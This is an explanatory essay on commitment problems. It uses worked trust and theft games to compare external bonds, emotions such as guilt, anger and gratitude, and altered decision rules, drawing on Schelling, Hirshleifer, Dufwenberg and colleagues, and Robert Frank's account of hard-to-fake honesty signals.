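# Why evolution built commitment out of emotions and preferences instead of better reasoning

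## What is a commitment problem, and what are the ways to solve it?

A person has a commitment problem when they would gain by being bound now to an act that will later be against their interest. A borrower gets a loan only if the lender expects repayment, yet once she has the money, repaying it is a loss to her. If the lender knows that nothing binds her to repay, he won't lend, and both miss a deal they wanted. Threats have the same problem. A shopkeeper would be safer if thieves believed he would hunt them down no matter what, but after a theft the hunt may cost him more than the goods were worth. Thieves can foresee this, so they have reason to doubt that he would do it.

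Commitment problems belong to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The American economist Thomas Schelling gave them their classic treatment in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Myerson recalls in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten later credited Schelling with being the first to point out the importance of being able to make firm commitments. In the 1980s two more economists, Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank, applied the idea to biology, proposing that emotions such as anger and guilt evolved because people known to have them can make threats and promises that others believe.

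In *Virtue is a grace*, the science writer Matt Ridley (1996) retells two of Frank's everyday cases. In the first, two friends consider opening a restaurant, where one would cook and the other would keep the books, and each could easily cheat the other. If they are purely rational, they never open it, or they ruin it by each trying to cheat first. In the second, a farmer wants to keep a neighbour's cattle out of his wheat, but a lawsuit would cost more than the wheat they eat is worth. A purely rational farmer therefore doesn't sue, and he keeps losing wheat.

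### Two small games

Two games model the restaurant and the wheat field. In the trust game, a truster decides whether to rely on a trustee, who then decides whether to honour that trust. In the theft game, a thief decides whether to steal from an owner, who then decides whether to punish the thief. The numbers are material payoffs, which represent money or food and ultimately offspring.

| Game | What happens | First mover gets | Second mover gets |
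|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Truster holds back | 1 | 1 |
| Trust | Truster trusts, trustee honours it | 2 | 2 |
| Trust | Truster trusts, trustee betrays | 0 | 3 |
| Theft | Thief leaves the owner alone | 0 | 10 |
| Theft | Thief steals, owner lets it go | 4 | 6 |
| Theft | Thief steals, owner punishes | −4 | 3 |

If all the players care only about their own payoffs, and all know this about one another, game theorists can solve the games by backward induction. They start from the last move, work out what that player will do, and then ask what an earlier player who foresees this will choose. In the trust game, the trustee moves last. He gets 3 by betraying and 2 by honouring, so he betrays. The truster foresees this, so she expects 0 from trusting and 1 from holding back. She holds back, and each ends with 1. In the theft game, the owner moves last. After a theft he has 6 if he lets the matter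 go and 3 if he punishes, so he lets it go. The thief foresees this and steals, because stealing brings 4 and not stealing brings 0.

If the trustee could not betray the truster and she knew it, she would trust him because she would get 2 instead of 1, and he would also get 2 instead of 1. Similarly, if the thief knew that the owner could not help punishing him, he would expect theft to leave him with −4, so he would stay away and the owner would keep 10 instead of 6. The selfish trustee and the selfish owner made no errors. Each would take the larger payoff whenever he had a choice, and each ended up poorer because other people anticipated this and acted accordingly.

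A trustee bound by a promise gives up 1 every time someone trusts him, while an owner bound by a threat loses 3 each time a thief doesn't take him seriously and nothing otherwise. Honoured trust also raises the joint total from 2 to 4, whereas deterring a theft only affects who holds the 10 that owner and thief have between them. That total is the same whether the thief steals and goes unpunished or never comes. Commitment is therefore not the same as cooperation, since it can help a bully as well as a business partner.

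The binding need not be perfect either. If the truster puts the chance of honourable treatment at *p*, trusting is worth 2*p* to her, which is more than 1 when *p* is above one half. If the thief puts the chance of punishment at *q*, theft is worth 4(1 − *q*) − 4*q*, which is less than 0 when *q* is above one half. In these games, a fairly good guess about the other player is enough. But the guess needs some basis, so a great deal depends on observability, the degree to which others can tell what an individual's preferences are (or, more broadly, what he is going to do).

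The players here meet only once. If they expected to meet repeatedly, a selfish trustee could have reason to honour trust to keep future business. That is reciprocity, a separate explanation of good conduct with its own large literature. Commitment, by contrast, can work between strangers who will never see each other again.

### Why losing an option can pay

Schelling argued that an extra option can hurt the person who has it, even if they never use it, because other people respond to the options one has. An army that burns the bridges behind it shows the enemy that it cannot be induced to retreat. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. The law seems cruel to the victims, but pirates gain much less by threatening people who are afraid to pay. The secret ballot stops voters from proving how they voted, which prevents them from selling their votes but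 also makes it useless to threaten them. Schelling concluded that being visibly rational is not always an advantage in a conflict, and that a person may rationally wish to be somewhat less rational.

He says in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea as a graduate student from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, not the book itself. He then saw it in practice repeatedly during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

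Schelling also defined commitment exactly, as visibly and irreversibly reducing some of one's own payoffs. To remove the temptation in the trust game, the trustee must cut more than 1 from the 3 that he would get by betraying. In the theft game, the owner must cut more than 3 from the 6 that he would keep by letting the thief go. A player who does this gains even though he has only lowered his own payoffs, because the payoff he reduced was what kept the other player from acting as the first player wanted.

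A commitment can deter someone only if he learns of it before he commits himself to acting. An owner who binds himself in secret gives up his freedom without deterring the thief. If he binds himself after the thief is already committed to stealing, he guarantees the outcome that is bad for both (−4 and 3). An announced punishment requires a commitment only when the speaker would rather not carry it out when the time comes, and Schelling reserves the word "threat" for this case. If someone tells a trespasser that he will call the police, and would gladly do so, Schelling calls that a warning, and the speaker only has to convince the trespasser that it is true.

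The problem arises because what is best before the other player moves differs from what is best afterwards. Before the truster decides, the trustee does better as someone who will honour trust (2) than as someone who will betray it (1). Once she has trusted him, he does better by betraying her (3) than by honouring her trust (2). His preferences are the same, but her decision, which his character influenced, is now in the past, and nothing he does next can affect it. Economists call these two standpoints *ex ante* and *ex post*.

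A commitment problem can also arise within one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes series of choices that serve a person badly even though each choice seems to suit what the person cares about. In one of Schelling's examples, a man who wants to stop smoking goes deep into the woods without cigarettes so that he can't give in later. In the trust and theft games, nobody is weak-willed, and people bind themselves because someone else can anticipate what they would otherwise do.

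### An outside device

The most familiar solution changes the material payoffs. Suppose the trustee deposits a bond of 1.5 with a third party, who gives it to charity if he betrays the truster. Betrayal now brings him 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, while honouring her trust still brings 2. The truster can see this, so she trusts him, and he honours her trust and gets his deposit back.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives a more elaborate example. A buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer and holds out for more. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house. The law also provides simpler commitment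 devices. For example, corporations have the "right" to be sued, which helps them borrow because creditors can take them to court.

These devices depend on other people. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet, which would return the bargaining to where it began. Bets must also be enforceable, and courts must exist. Schelling found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. In one of his examples, a kidnapper would like to free his victim, but she has no way to bind herself not to inform on him. She might confess a crime of her own that he could use against her, but Ridley notes that few victims have committed one as serious as kidnapping. People who lived before courts and written contracts had even fewer devices, though some, such as exchanging hostages, are ancient.

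### A changed motive

Suppose instead that nobody holds a deposit, but the trustee would feel guilty about betraying, and the guilt would feel as bad to him as a loss of 1.5. Betrayal is now worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 to him and honouring is worth 2, so he honours. Any guilt equivalent to a loss of more than 1 would have the same effect. In the theft game, anger plays this role: an owner will punish a thief if letting him get away would feel worse than a loss of 3. If the truster and the thief know of these feelings, they act as they would towards a trustee who had put down a deposit or an owner bound by a contract. Ridley describes such emotions as bringing distant losses into the present, where they can compete with temptation.

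Schelling had come close to this in 1956. He wrote that one way to make a threat believable is to pretend that one's desire for revenge outweighs the damage to oneself, and that this option is probably most available to people who really are vengeful.

The guilty trustee still reasons like the selfish one. He compares two payoffs and chooses the larger, and the truster can still predict his choice by backward induction. Guilt changes only how he values the payoffs; if he betrayed her, he would still receive the full 3. The drawback is that people also feel guilt when it doesn't benefit them. Ridley mentions people who tip a waiter in a restaurant they will never visit again, or give to charity anonymously. On Frank's account, such acts bring no return of their own and are an unavoidable side effect of having the sentiments.

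### A changed decision procedure

Another possible solution keeps the trustee's preferences the same, at 2 for honouring trust and 3 for betraying it, but changes the rule he uses to act on them. Philosophers and decision theorists have worked out several such rules.

David Gauthier's solution comes from his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A straightforward maximiser takes the best payoff open to him at every choice. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people of the same disposition, even when breaking them would pay, and otherwise maximises like anybody else. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarises the case for becoming a constrained maximiser as being that the disposition brings the highest utility one can in practice attain in dealings with others who share it. Edward McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988) attributes the gain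 to the opportunities a person gets, not to the choices he then makes. McClennen distinguishes the two types by how they act when two people play a long but finite series of games. Even a straightforward maximiser may cooperate early on to keep the other player cooperating, but only a constrained maximiser cooperates in the last round, and he does so if he expects the other player to be one too.

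McClennen's own proposal is resolute choice. A resolute person carries out a plan because it was the best plan to adopt, with no change in what he wants. The trustee's best available plan was to honour trust, since the truster would have held back from anyone who planned to betray her, and he sticks to it. McClennen adds a refinement that makes resolute choice harder to distinguish from a change in motives. He says the resolute agent never acts against his preferences among the *actions* before him, but declines to maximise his preference among *outcomes* considered separately. The trustees still differ in how they rank the outcomes. A guilty trustee likes 3 obtained by betrayal less than 2 obtained honestly, while a resolute trustee would still like the 3 better but doesn't take it.

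An updateless policy is the rule that would have been best to adopt before a situation arose, and the agent follows it even when breaking it would now benefit him more. It is called updateless because he doesn't revise his choice of rule in light of what has happened since. Even after the truster has trusted him, he asks which rule would have served him best given that she could foresee it. The rule "honour" would have given him 2 and "betray" 1, so he honours her trust. He can work this out on the spot, so the procedure also covers situations he never thought about in advance.

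These procedures agree in the trust game but can differ elsewhere. Gauthier's disposition concerns agreements with like-minded people, so as it stands it gives an owner no reason to punish a thief. A resolute owner would punish if he had planned to, and an updateless owner would punish if thieves could foresee what sort of owner he was. An updateless policy also differs from guilt when nothing about the trustee affects whether the truster trusts him. His best rule is then to betray her and take 3, but a trustee prone to guilt would still honour her trust.

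Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to follow any of these procedures. *Preference's Progress* sets out one reading of Gauthier, on which a choice is rational if it expresses a disposition whose adoption maximised utility. Derek Parfit rejected this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, but that the act itself is still irrational. His objection is serious for a theory of what people ought to do, but it has much less force against a theory of what evolved, because a trustee who honours trust gets his payoff of 2 whether or not his choice is rational.

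The remedies compare as follows when a bond and a feeling of guilt are both set at 1.5. The first figure in each pair is for honouring and the second is for betraying.

| Trustee | Material payoffs | What he wants (utility) | Rule at the last move | Result if the truster knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish and unbound | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | Take the larger | No trust, 1 each |
| With a bond | 2 or 1.5 | 2 or 1.5 | Take the larger | Trust, 2 each |
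| With guilt | 2 or 3 | 2 or 1.5 | Take the larger | Trust, 2 each |
| With a changed procedure | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | Do what was best to plan | Trust, 2 each |

### What selection counts and what people want

The second and third columns of the table separate material payoffs from motives, which people often conflate when they talk about "self-interest." Natural selection acts on material payoffs, such as food secured, injuries avoided and, in the end, surviving offspring. The motives that drive an individual can have other aims. People eat sugar because they like sweetness, and few of them are thinking of calories or descendants. Ridley draws the same distinction, between immediate self-interest and ultimate reward, and calls it the key to Frank's theory. Guilt, for example, can make a person turn down an immediate material gain but leave him materially better off over a lifetime if it brings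 him partners he would not otherwise have had.

The argument becomes evolutionary when a population plays the trust game. If trusters can tell which trustees feel guilt, trustees with guilt earn 2 and those without it earn 1, so guilt spreads. If trusters cannot tell, a trustee who only looks guilt-prone earns 3, which undermines the argument. But trustees with a changed decision procedure are trusted by the same trusters and honour that trust, so they also earn 2. Selection based on the game's payoffs would therefore not favour guilt over the changed procedure, or the reverse.

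Yet people seem to commit themselves mostly through feelings. Those who keep a promise against their own interest tend to say they would have felt terrible breaking it, and those who pursue ruinous revenge are usually furious. Few report having worked out beforehand which policy would be best. It is puzzling that evolution built commitment out of feelings if a different way of deciding would have earned the same 2 without the guilt people feel even when nobody could have found out.

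## How do anger and gratitude make threats and promises believable?

People believe an angry person's threat or a grateful person's promise because they can foresee what the feeling will make that person do. Hirshleifer gave this explanation in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, a 1984 working paper published in 1987. He came to the idea after a dispute with another economist, Gary Becker, about how much benevolence can achieve without threats. In the introduction to *The Dark Side of the Force*, his later collection of papers on conflict, he again asks why anyone should believe a threat or a promise.

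### The generous father and the last word

Becker argued in 1974 that one benevolent head of a family can get selfish members to cooperate, a result economists call the rotten-kid theorem. As Collins retells it in *Altruists and the knowledge problem*, an egoist who hurts an altruist leaves the altruist with less to give away, so the egoist may lose more in gifts than he gains by the harm.

Suppose a father has an income of 10 and his son has 2. The father cares about both of them and wants them to have equal amounts, so he gives his son 4 and each ends with 6. The son can do something that brings him 1 and costs his father 5. If he does it before his father gives, the family has 8 to divide instead of 12, and each ends with 4. So the son refrains, even though he cares only about himself. The father also gains from his kindness. A selfish father would give nothing, so his son would have no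 reason to hold back, and the father would end with 5 instead of 6.

Hirshleifer replied in 1977, in a short paper subtitled "The Importance of Having the Last Word," that the result depends on who moves last. If the father gives first, the son already has the money and takes his extra 1. A father who didn't foresee this would give 4 and end with 1, while his son would end with 7. A father who did foresee it would give only 1, and each would end with 4. Both would be better off if the son could bind himself to behave, so they have a commitment problem that the father's love doesn't solve. The loving father also ends with less than a selfish one, who would still have 5.

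*The Affections and the Passions* (Hirshleifer, 1993) treats Shakespeare's *King Lear* as a case in which benevolence fails to bring about cooperation. Lear gives his kingdom to two of his daughters and then has to rely on their kindness.

Moving last isn't always enough either. Collins points out that an egoist will still do harm if he gains enough by it. If the son could take 8 by doing his father 9 worth of damage, he would have 10 and his father 1. The father would like to even things out, but he can't make his son give anything back. In *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, Dijkstra (2007) worked out more general conditions. An altruist who moves last gets her best outcome only if the selfish party can't change how much she must give up to raise his payoff by one unit. An altruist who moves first gets hers only if the selfish party's action affects, at the margin, no one's payoff but his own.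 The son's act reduces his father's payoff by 5, so a father who gives first can't get the outcome he most wants.

### Affections and passions

Hirshleifer calls the father's benevolence an affection, meaning a stable goodwill or ill will towards a particular person. He contrasts affections with passions, which respond to what the other person did, such as anger at an unfriendly act or gratitude for a friendly one. He argues that either an affection or a passion can induce a selfish person to cooperate, within limits.

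Suppose that the second player in the trust and theft games wants to maximise his own payoff plus *a* times the other player's. A selfish person has an *a* of 0, a benevolent person a positive *a* and a malevolent person a negative one. A trustee values honouring the truster's trust at 2 + 2*a* and betraying it at 3, so he honours it if he is benevolent enough that *a* is above 1/2. After a theft, an owner values letting the thief go at 6 + 4*a* and punishing him at 3 − 4*a*, so he punishes if he is malevolent enough that *a* is below −3/8.

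No fixed value of *a* meets both conditions. Someone benevolent enough to keep his promises lets thieves go, and someone malevolent enough to punish thieves betrays people who trust him. A person with passions can both keep promises and punish thieves because his *a* depends on what the other player has just done.

| Second mover | Value of *a* | If trusted | If robbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | Betrays | Lets it go |
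| Always benevolent | 0.6 | Honours | Lets it go |
| Always malevolent | −0.5 | Betrays | Punishes |
| Grateful and angry | 0.6 after trust, −0.5 after theft | Honours | Punishes |

With these numbers, the grateful trustee values the truster's gain of 2 at 1.2, which is more than the 1 he gives up by honouring her trust. The angry owner values the thief's loss of 8 at 4, which is more than the 3 he loses by punishing the thief. The truster will therefore trust the trustee if she knows he will be grateful, and the thief will stay away if he knows the owner will be angry.

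The malevolent owner seems to deter thieves just as well, but only because the game gives him no chance to hurt a neighbour who has left him alone. If he had that chance, with the same losses of 3 to himself and 8 to the neighbour, he would take it, because he values the neighbour's loss at 4 whether or not there has been a theft. The neighbour would then end with −8 if he stayed away and −4 if he stole, so he would do better by stealing. Anger deters him because he can avoid the punishment by not stealing, which he can't do when the owner hates him.

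*Game Theory and "Commitment"* (2007), a blogger's summary of a later chapter by Hirshleifer, distinguishes pre-emptive from reactive commitment. Pre-emptive commitment means moving first and being unable to take it back. If a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about where, whoever commits to a place first gets their way. But committing first would hurt a general whose enemy can see whether he has prepared to defend the land or the sea. Reactive commitment means being bound in advance to a particular response, as people are by threats and promises. Anger and gratitude create reactive commitments, so they work only if the person who feels them can act after the other party has. Lear's anger is no threat to his daughters because he has already given away everything he might have withheld from them.

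The same summary explains that combining a threat with a promise can help because a believable promise can make up for a doubtful threat. In the theft game, a thief stays away if he puts the chance of punishment above one half. Suppose the owner would also give 2, out of gratitude, to a neighbour who left his goods alone. If the neighbour is sure of the gift, he will steal only if he expects theft to be worth more than 2, so he stays away if he puts the chance of punishment above one quarter. The owner ends with 8, which is less than the 10 he would keep if the threat alone worked but more than the 6 he would have after an unpunished theft.

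### When a passion creates wealth and when it only moves it

Gratitude leads to the efficient outcome in the trust game, while anger in the theft game only changes who holds the 10. Hirshleifer builds *The Dark Side of the Force* on a similar contrast. People can make a living by production and exchange, which increase total wealth, or by predation and conflict, which redistribute wealth and waste some of it.

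But anger can also increase the total if it protects something that people would not otherwise produce. Suppose the owner's 10 is a crop that costs him 7 to grow. If he expects thieves to take 4, he would be left with only 6, so he doesn't plant. If his temper keeps them away, he plants and gains 3. In *Hold-Up*, Dufwenberg, Smith and Van Essen study a business version of this problem, in which people invest too little because a partner can later demand more of the proceeds and no contract prevents it. They show that credible revenge can reduce the problem, but only when the investor controls the proceeds, and their experiment supports this prediction.

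Gratitude can move wealth around without creating any. If a visitor brings a gift that cost him 1 and is worth 1, and the grateful host gives back something worth 2, the visitor gains 1 at the host's expense.

Selection favours a passion that leaves the emotional person materially better off, even if it doesn't increase the total. An owner who keeps 10 will tend to leave more offspring than one who keeps 6, regardless of what happens to the thief. Hirshleifer stresses that feeling better about the outcome isn't enough. In his comparison, a player who follows the "Silver Rule," returning like for like, loses the evolutionary competition to a selfish rational player unless he has a good enough chance of detecting that his opponent is selfish. The trust game shows why. If trusters recognise a selfish trustee with probability *d* and otherwise trust him, he earns 1 when recognised and 3 when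 not, for an average of 3 − 2*d*. A grateful trustee whom they always trust earns 2, so gratitude does better only if *d* is above one half.

### What anger costs

An angry owner loses nothing when his temper deters thieves, but some thieves are drunk or desperate, and others have never heard of it. If a fraction *f* of them steal anyway, he averages 10(1 − *f*) + 3*f*, or 10 − 7*f*. A calm owner whom everyone robs gets 6, so anger leaves an owner better off as long as fewer than four in seven thieves ignore it. That threshold falls as punishment becomes more dangerous. If punishing a thief reduced the owner's payoff by 12 instead of 3, and he was still angry enough to do it, he would be better off only if fewer than one in four thieves ignored his anger.

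Anger can also lead to greater losses if the thief has a temper. Suppose a thief who is punished will take revenge, which loses him 1 and the owner 5. Punishing him now leaves the owner with −2 instead of 3, so an owner who knows this will punish only if satisfying his anger is worth more than 8 to him. If it is worth 4, he lets the thief go, though he would have punished a thief who would not take revenge. If it is worth 9 and the thief knows it, the thief stays away, since he would end with −5. They fight only when at least one of them misjudges how angry the other will get, and then the owner ends with −2 and the thief with −5, a total of −7 where there had been 10. Schnakenberg and Wayne, in *Anger and Political Conflict Dynamics*, accordingly assume incomplete information in their model of conflict between groups.

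When thieves evolve worse tempers, selection favours owners with even worse ones, and the fights caused by misjudgement do more harm. A population could become angrier without anyone being safer, which is a serious problem for the idea that evolution simply favoured more anger.

Anger works equally well for extortion. Suppose a bully demands 4 from the owner, and if the bully attacked, he would lose 3 and the owner would lose 8. A selfish bully wouldn't attack after a refusal, so the owner could ignore him. But if a refusal would make the bully angry enough to outweigh a loss of 3, the owner would be left with 6 if he gave in and 2 if he refused, so he gives in and the bully gains 4. Hirshleifer's passions are responses to unfriendly acts, but a bully who feels insulted when people refuse his demands has a passion too.

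A rival theory holds that this is close to what anger is for. *Grammar of Anger* (2017) sets out this *recalibrational* theory, on which anger evolved to bargain for better treatment. The two basic ways to bargain are threatening harm and offering benefits, and an organism can make either depend on how the other party behaves. Like Hirshleifer's theory, this one treats anger as a way to influence what other people do. But bargaining for better treatment includes demanding a larger share as much as defending what one already has. The theft game is consistent with both theories, because an owner who deters a thief is also getting better treatment.

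### Threats that make people angry enough to carry them out

Hirshleifer's account does not explain what makes an act unfriendly enough to provoke anger. In their working paper *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) draw on psychology to answer that people get angry when they do worse than they expected. In one of their games, the first mover can either share $20, taking $7 and leaving $13 for the responder, or grab. If she grabs, the responder can either accept $3 while she takes $17, or punish her so that both get nothing.

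They define a player's frustration as the payoff he had expected minus the best he can still expect, or zero if that is negative. His utility is

own money − *θ* × frustration × other player's money,

where *θ* (theta) measures how much he wants to hurt the other player when frustrated. Suppose that the responder expected the first mover to share. He expected $13 and can now get at most $3, so his frustration is 10. Accepting is worth 3 − *θ* × 10 × 17 to him and punishing is worth 0. He punishes if *θ* is above 3/170, or about 0.018. If he had expected her to grab, he expected $3 and can still get it, so he isn't frustrated and accepts no matter how large his *θ* is.

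The game therefore has two stable outcomes when the responder's *θ* is large enough. In one, both players expect her to share, and she does because he would punish her for grabbing. In the other, both expect her to grab, and she does because he wouldn't punish her for it. The second outcome shows that a bad temper alone doesn't protect a responder who has come to expect bad treatment.

This gives threats a role they don't have in standard game theory, where a message that doesn't affect payoffs wouldn't change what the responder wants. Suppose he threatens to punish her if she grabs, she believes him, and he believes that she does. He now expects her to share, so if she grabbed, he would be frustrated enough to carry out the threat. Dufwenberg and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium in which he threatens and she shares, although she would have grabbed without the threat.

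The formula also fits the theft game. An owner who expected to keep 10 and can now keep at most 6 has a frustration of 4. Letting the thief go is worth 6 − 16*θ* to the owner and punishing is worth 3 + 16*θ*, so he punishes if 32*θ* is more than 3. His anger again has to be worth more than 3, but it is worth nothing if he expected the theft, because then he has no frustration.

The threat might also make the first mover angry. She had expected $17 and can now hope for only $7, and if her *θ* is above about 0.054, she would rather both got nothing than hand the responder $13. Dufwenberg and colleagues prove that this mutual anger can't occur in an equilibrium where neither player randomises. In such an equilibrium, the responder would expect her to grab, so he wouldn't be frustrated when she did, and he would accept. The result assumes that both players predict each other correctly, so it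 doesn't rule out fights between people who misjudge each other.

They tested the model on 294 people at Virginia Tech, who played 20 rounds with changing partners. Punishing cost the responder between $1 and $5, depending on the round. In half of the sessions, responders could send the first mover a message in their own words, and 54% of these messages contained a threat. First movers shared in 58% of rounds in these sessions, compared with 41% in sessions without messages.

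| Message | First mover shares | Responder accepts a grab | Responder punishes a grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 65.8% | 19.5% | 14.7% |
| Other | 46.4% | 44.1% | 9.5% |

Responders who had made a threat punished 43% of grabs, compared with 18% for those who had sent another message. The players' reported beliefs changed as the model predicts. First movers who received a threat thought punishment more likely, and responders who sent one were more confident that the other player would share. Once Dufwenberg and colleagues controlled for the first movers' beliefs and plans, the threat had no significant further effect on whether first movers shared.

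This supports Hirshleifer's central claim, since people paid to carry out threats that nothing outside them enforced, and others took the threats seriously. It is weaker evidence that the threats created the anger. Responders chose whether to threaten, so those who already meant to punish may have been more likely to say so. Overall, responders punished 30% of grabs whether or not messages were allowed. Dufwenberg and colleagues answer that the grabs responders faced in the two sets of sessions weren't comparable, and that responders' plans, recorded before play, included more punishment when messages were allowed. They also found that the same person punished more often after making a threat, but people may have threatened mainly in rounds when they already felt like punishing. A dislike of going back on one's word could also produce much the same results without any anger.

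The material payoffs fit the darker side of Hirshleifer's argument. Allowing messages raised the responders' earnings and lowered the first movers'. Sharing always gave the responder more than half of the $20, so a successful threat won the larger part for the person who made it. The players' combined earnings rose by $1.05 per round, entirely because fewer rounds ended in punishment, the only outcome that doesn't divide the full $20. But deterrence was costly here too, since in the basic game 14.7% of rounds with a threat ended in punishment, compared with 9.5% of rounds with another message.

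In the basic game without messages, responders punished 65% of grabs when punishing cost them $1 and 8% when it cost $5. Their anger seems to have been one motive among others, which a large enough loss could outweigh. Many of their threats were also empty. In the basic game with messages, 57% of the grabs that followed a threat went unpunished. First movers could judge a threat only by its written words, and a responder who didn't intend to punish could write the same words as one who did.

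## How can an honest conscience survive among people who might fake one?

Anyone can make a threat or a promise, so words alone can't show who will follow through. Robert Frank proposed that a conscience also shows in the body, through signs that people can't fully control. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), he gives the example of blushing. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known to blush can help a person a great deal where trust matters. Frank's model works out which tastes would emerge if tastes depended on how well they helped people solve commitment problems. He developed the idea in his book *Passions Within Reason* (1988).

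As Koliofotis (2021) describes the model in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, people pair up once for a joint venture that is a prisoner's dilemma. Each person does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both cheat. Honest people don't cheat even when nobody could punish them for it, whereas dishonest people always cheat in that situation.

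Suppose two honest partners earn 4 each, and two cheats who deal with each other earn 2 each. A cheat who deals with an honest partner earns 6 and leaves the partner with 0. These are material payoffs, so the type that earns more becomes more common.

### How easily people can tell the types apart

If honest people and cheats look alike, they pair up at random. Let *h* be the share of honest people in the population. An honest person meets another with probability *h* and earns 4*h* on average. A cheat earns 6*h* + 2(1 − *h*), which is 2 + 4*h*. The cheat is therefore ahead by 2 whatever the mixture, so honest people die out and everyone ends up earning 2.

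Cheats die out instead if anyone can recognise them at a glance. In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Frank imagines that every cheat is born with a letter D on the forehead. Honest people then deal only with each other and earn 4, while cheats can deal only with other cheats and earn 2.

Real societies contain both honest and dishonest people, and Frank explains this by the effort it takes to tell them apart. Suppose an honest person earns 4 with an honest partner and 0 with a dishonest one, and finding out for certain who is honest reduces his earnings by 1. If he checks, he finds an honest partner and keeps 4 − 1 = 3. If he doesn't, he earns 4*h* on average, where *h* is the share of people who are honest. Checking is better when 4*h* is below 3, which means when fewer than 75% of people are honest.

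| Honest share | What honest people do | Honest people earn | Cheats earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Check | 3 | 2 |
| 70% | Check | 3 | 2 |
| 80% | Trust everyone | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 90% | Trust everyone | 3.6 | 5.6 |

When fewer than 75% of people are honest, honest people check their partners and outearn the cheats, so honesty spreads. Above 75%, checking is no longer worth the effort, and cheats become more common because nobody is looking for them. The population therefore settles at 75% honest.

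At that point an honest person earns 3 whether he checks or not, so some can check while others don't. Suppose one in three honest people skips the check, which makes these unwary people a quarter of the whole population. If people meet at random and the cheats whom checkers turn away pair up with each other, a cheat finds an unwary partner a quarter of the time and averages 6 × ¼ + 2 × ¾ = 3, the same as everyone else. The cheats survive because some honest people don't check, and those people do as well as the checkers because most of the people they meet are honest.

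More generally, if checking a partner's character lowers an honest person's payoff by *c*, honest people stop checking when their share of the population passes 1 − *c*/4. The population ends up 90% honest when *c* is 0.4 and 60% honest when it is 1.6. If *c* is above 2, an honest person who checks earns less than cheats earn from each other, and honesty disappears. Frank also concludes that the more judging character reduces payoffs, the more cheats a society will contain.

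A flat fee of 1 understates the cost of searching when honest people are rare, though. If only one person in ten is honest, finding an honest partner takes about ten inspections. If each inspection costs 0.64, the search costs 0.64/*h* on average, and an honest person who checks earns 4 − 0.64/*h*. That exceeds the 2 that cheats earn from each other only if more than 32% of people are honest. The population can still settle at a mixture, now 80% honest, but honesty can't spread from a handful of people. If each inspection cost 1, searching would never be better than trusting everyone, and honesty couldn't survive.

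### When the sign is only sometimes right

In the 1987 version of the model, people judge each other's honesty by a visible feature whose strength depends partly on heredity and partly on chance. The heritable part is stronger on average in honest people, but some cheats still look more honest than some honest people do.

A careful observer combines what he sees with how common honesty is. Let *f*(H) be how often honest people show a sign of a given strength and *f*(D) how often dishonest people do. The chance that a person with that sign is honest is

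*h* × *f*(H) / [*h* × *f*(H) + (1 − *h*) × *f*(D)].

Suppose honest people show a certain expression three times as often as cheats. If half the population is honest, someone with that expression has a 75% chance of being honest. If 90% is honest, the chance rises to about 96%. So people have more reason to trust someone with that expression when more of the population is honest.

In a simplified version, each person either shows a clear sign of honesty or doesn't. Honest people show it 80% of the time and cheats 20% of the time. Everyone can see the sign without effort, and anyone who dislikes the available partners can work alone for a payoff of 2. Since everyone prefers a partner with the sign, those who show it pair up with each other.

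| Honest share | Honest people earn | Cheats earn |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.23 | 2.46 |
| 50% | 2.96 | 2.64 |
| 75% | 3.35 | 2.74 |
| 90% | 3.67 | 4.99 |

Honest people do better than cheats when they make up between one third and 80% of the population. Above 80%, even someone without the sign of honesty is more likely to be honest than not, so honest people start to accept partners without it. Cheats who don't look honest can then find victims too. The honest share therefore settles at 80%, even though checking for the sign takes no effort.

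When less than one third of the population is honest, too many of the people with the sign are cheats who happen to show it. The honest minority would then shrink, as it does when each inspection has its own cost. So the model can explain how honesty lasts once it is fairly common, but not how it became common.

### Why a blush is hard to fake, and how it could have begun

The signs Frank describes include breathing, posture, sweating and movements of the facial muscles. People can't simply decide not to blush or sweat the way they can choose their words. Frank also argues that the system producing such signs is complex. Someone who has never felt sympathy lacks the whole system for expressing it, and a single mutation is unlikely to supply all of it.

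Biologists have three main explanations for why animals' signals stay reliable when the sender would gain from lying. A signal may be such a burden that only some animals can bear it, or others may punish those who send it falsely. It may also be an index, a signal that an animal can't produce without having the quality it indicates. For example, a small toad can't produce a large toad's deep croak. Koliofotis classes Frank's emotional signs as indices, so producing them doesn't have to be a burden, though a person can still lose by being honest in a particular deal.

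In *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, Collins (2012) reports Frank's further argument that if people could easily copy an emotional expression, others would stop relying on it, and copying it would no longer bring any benefit. The expressions that people still rely on should therefore be hard to copy. This is a good reason to expect any signs in use to be fairly reliable, but it doesn't show that reliable signs had to exist.

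Blushing is also unusual because it marks the lie rather than the honest statement. A calm face is good evidence of honesty only in someone who would blush if he were lying, and a stranger's calm face could equally belong to someone who feels no shame. The absence of a blush therefore means little unless one knows something about the person, which makes blushing more useful among acquaintances than in a single meeting between strangers. A warm expression that comes with sympathy doesn't have this drawback.

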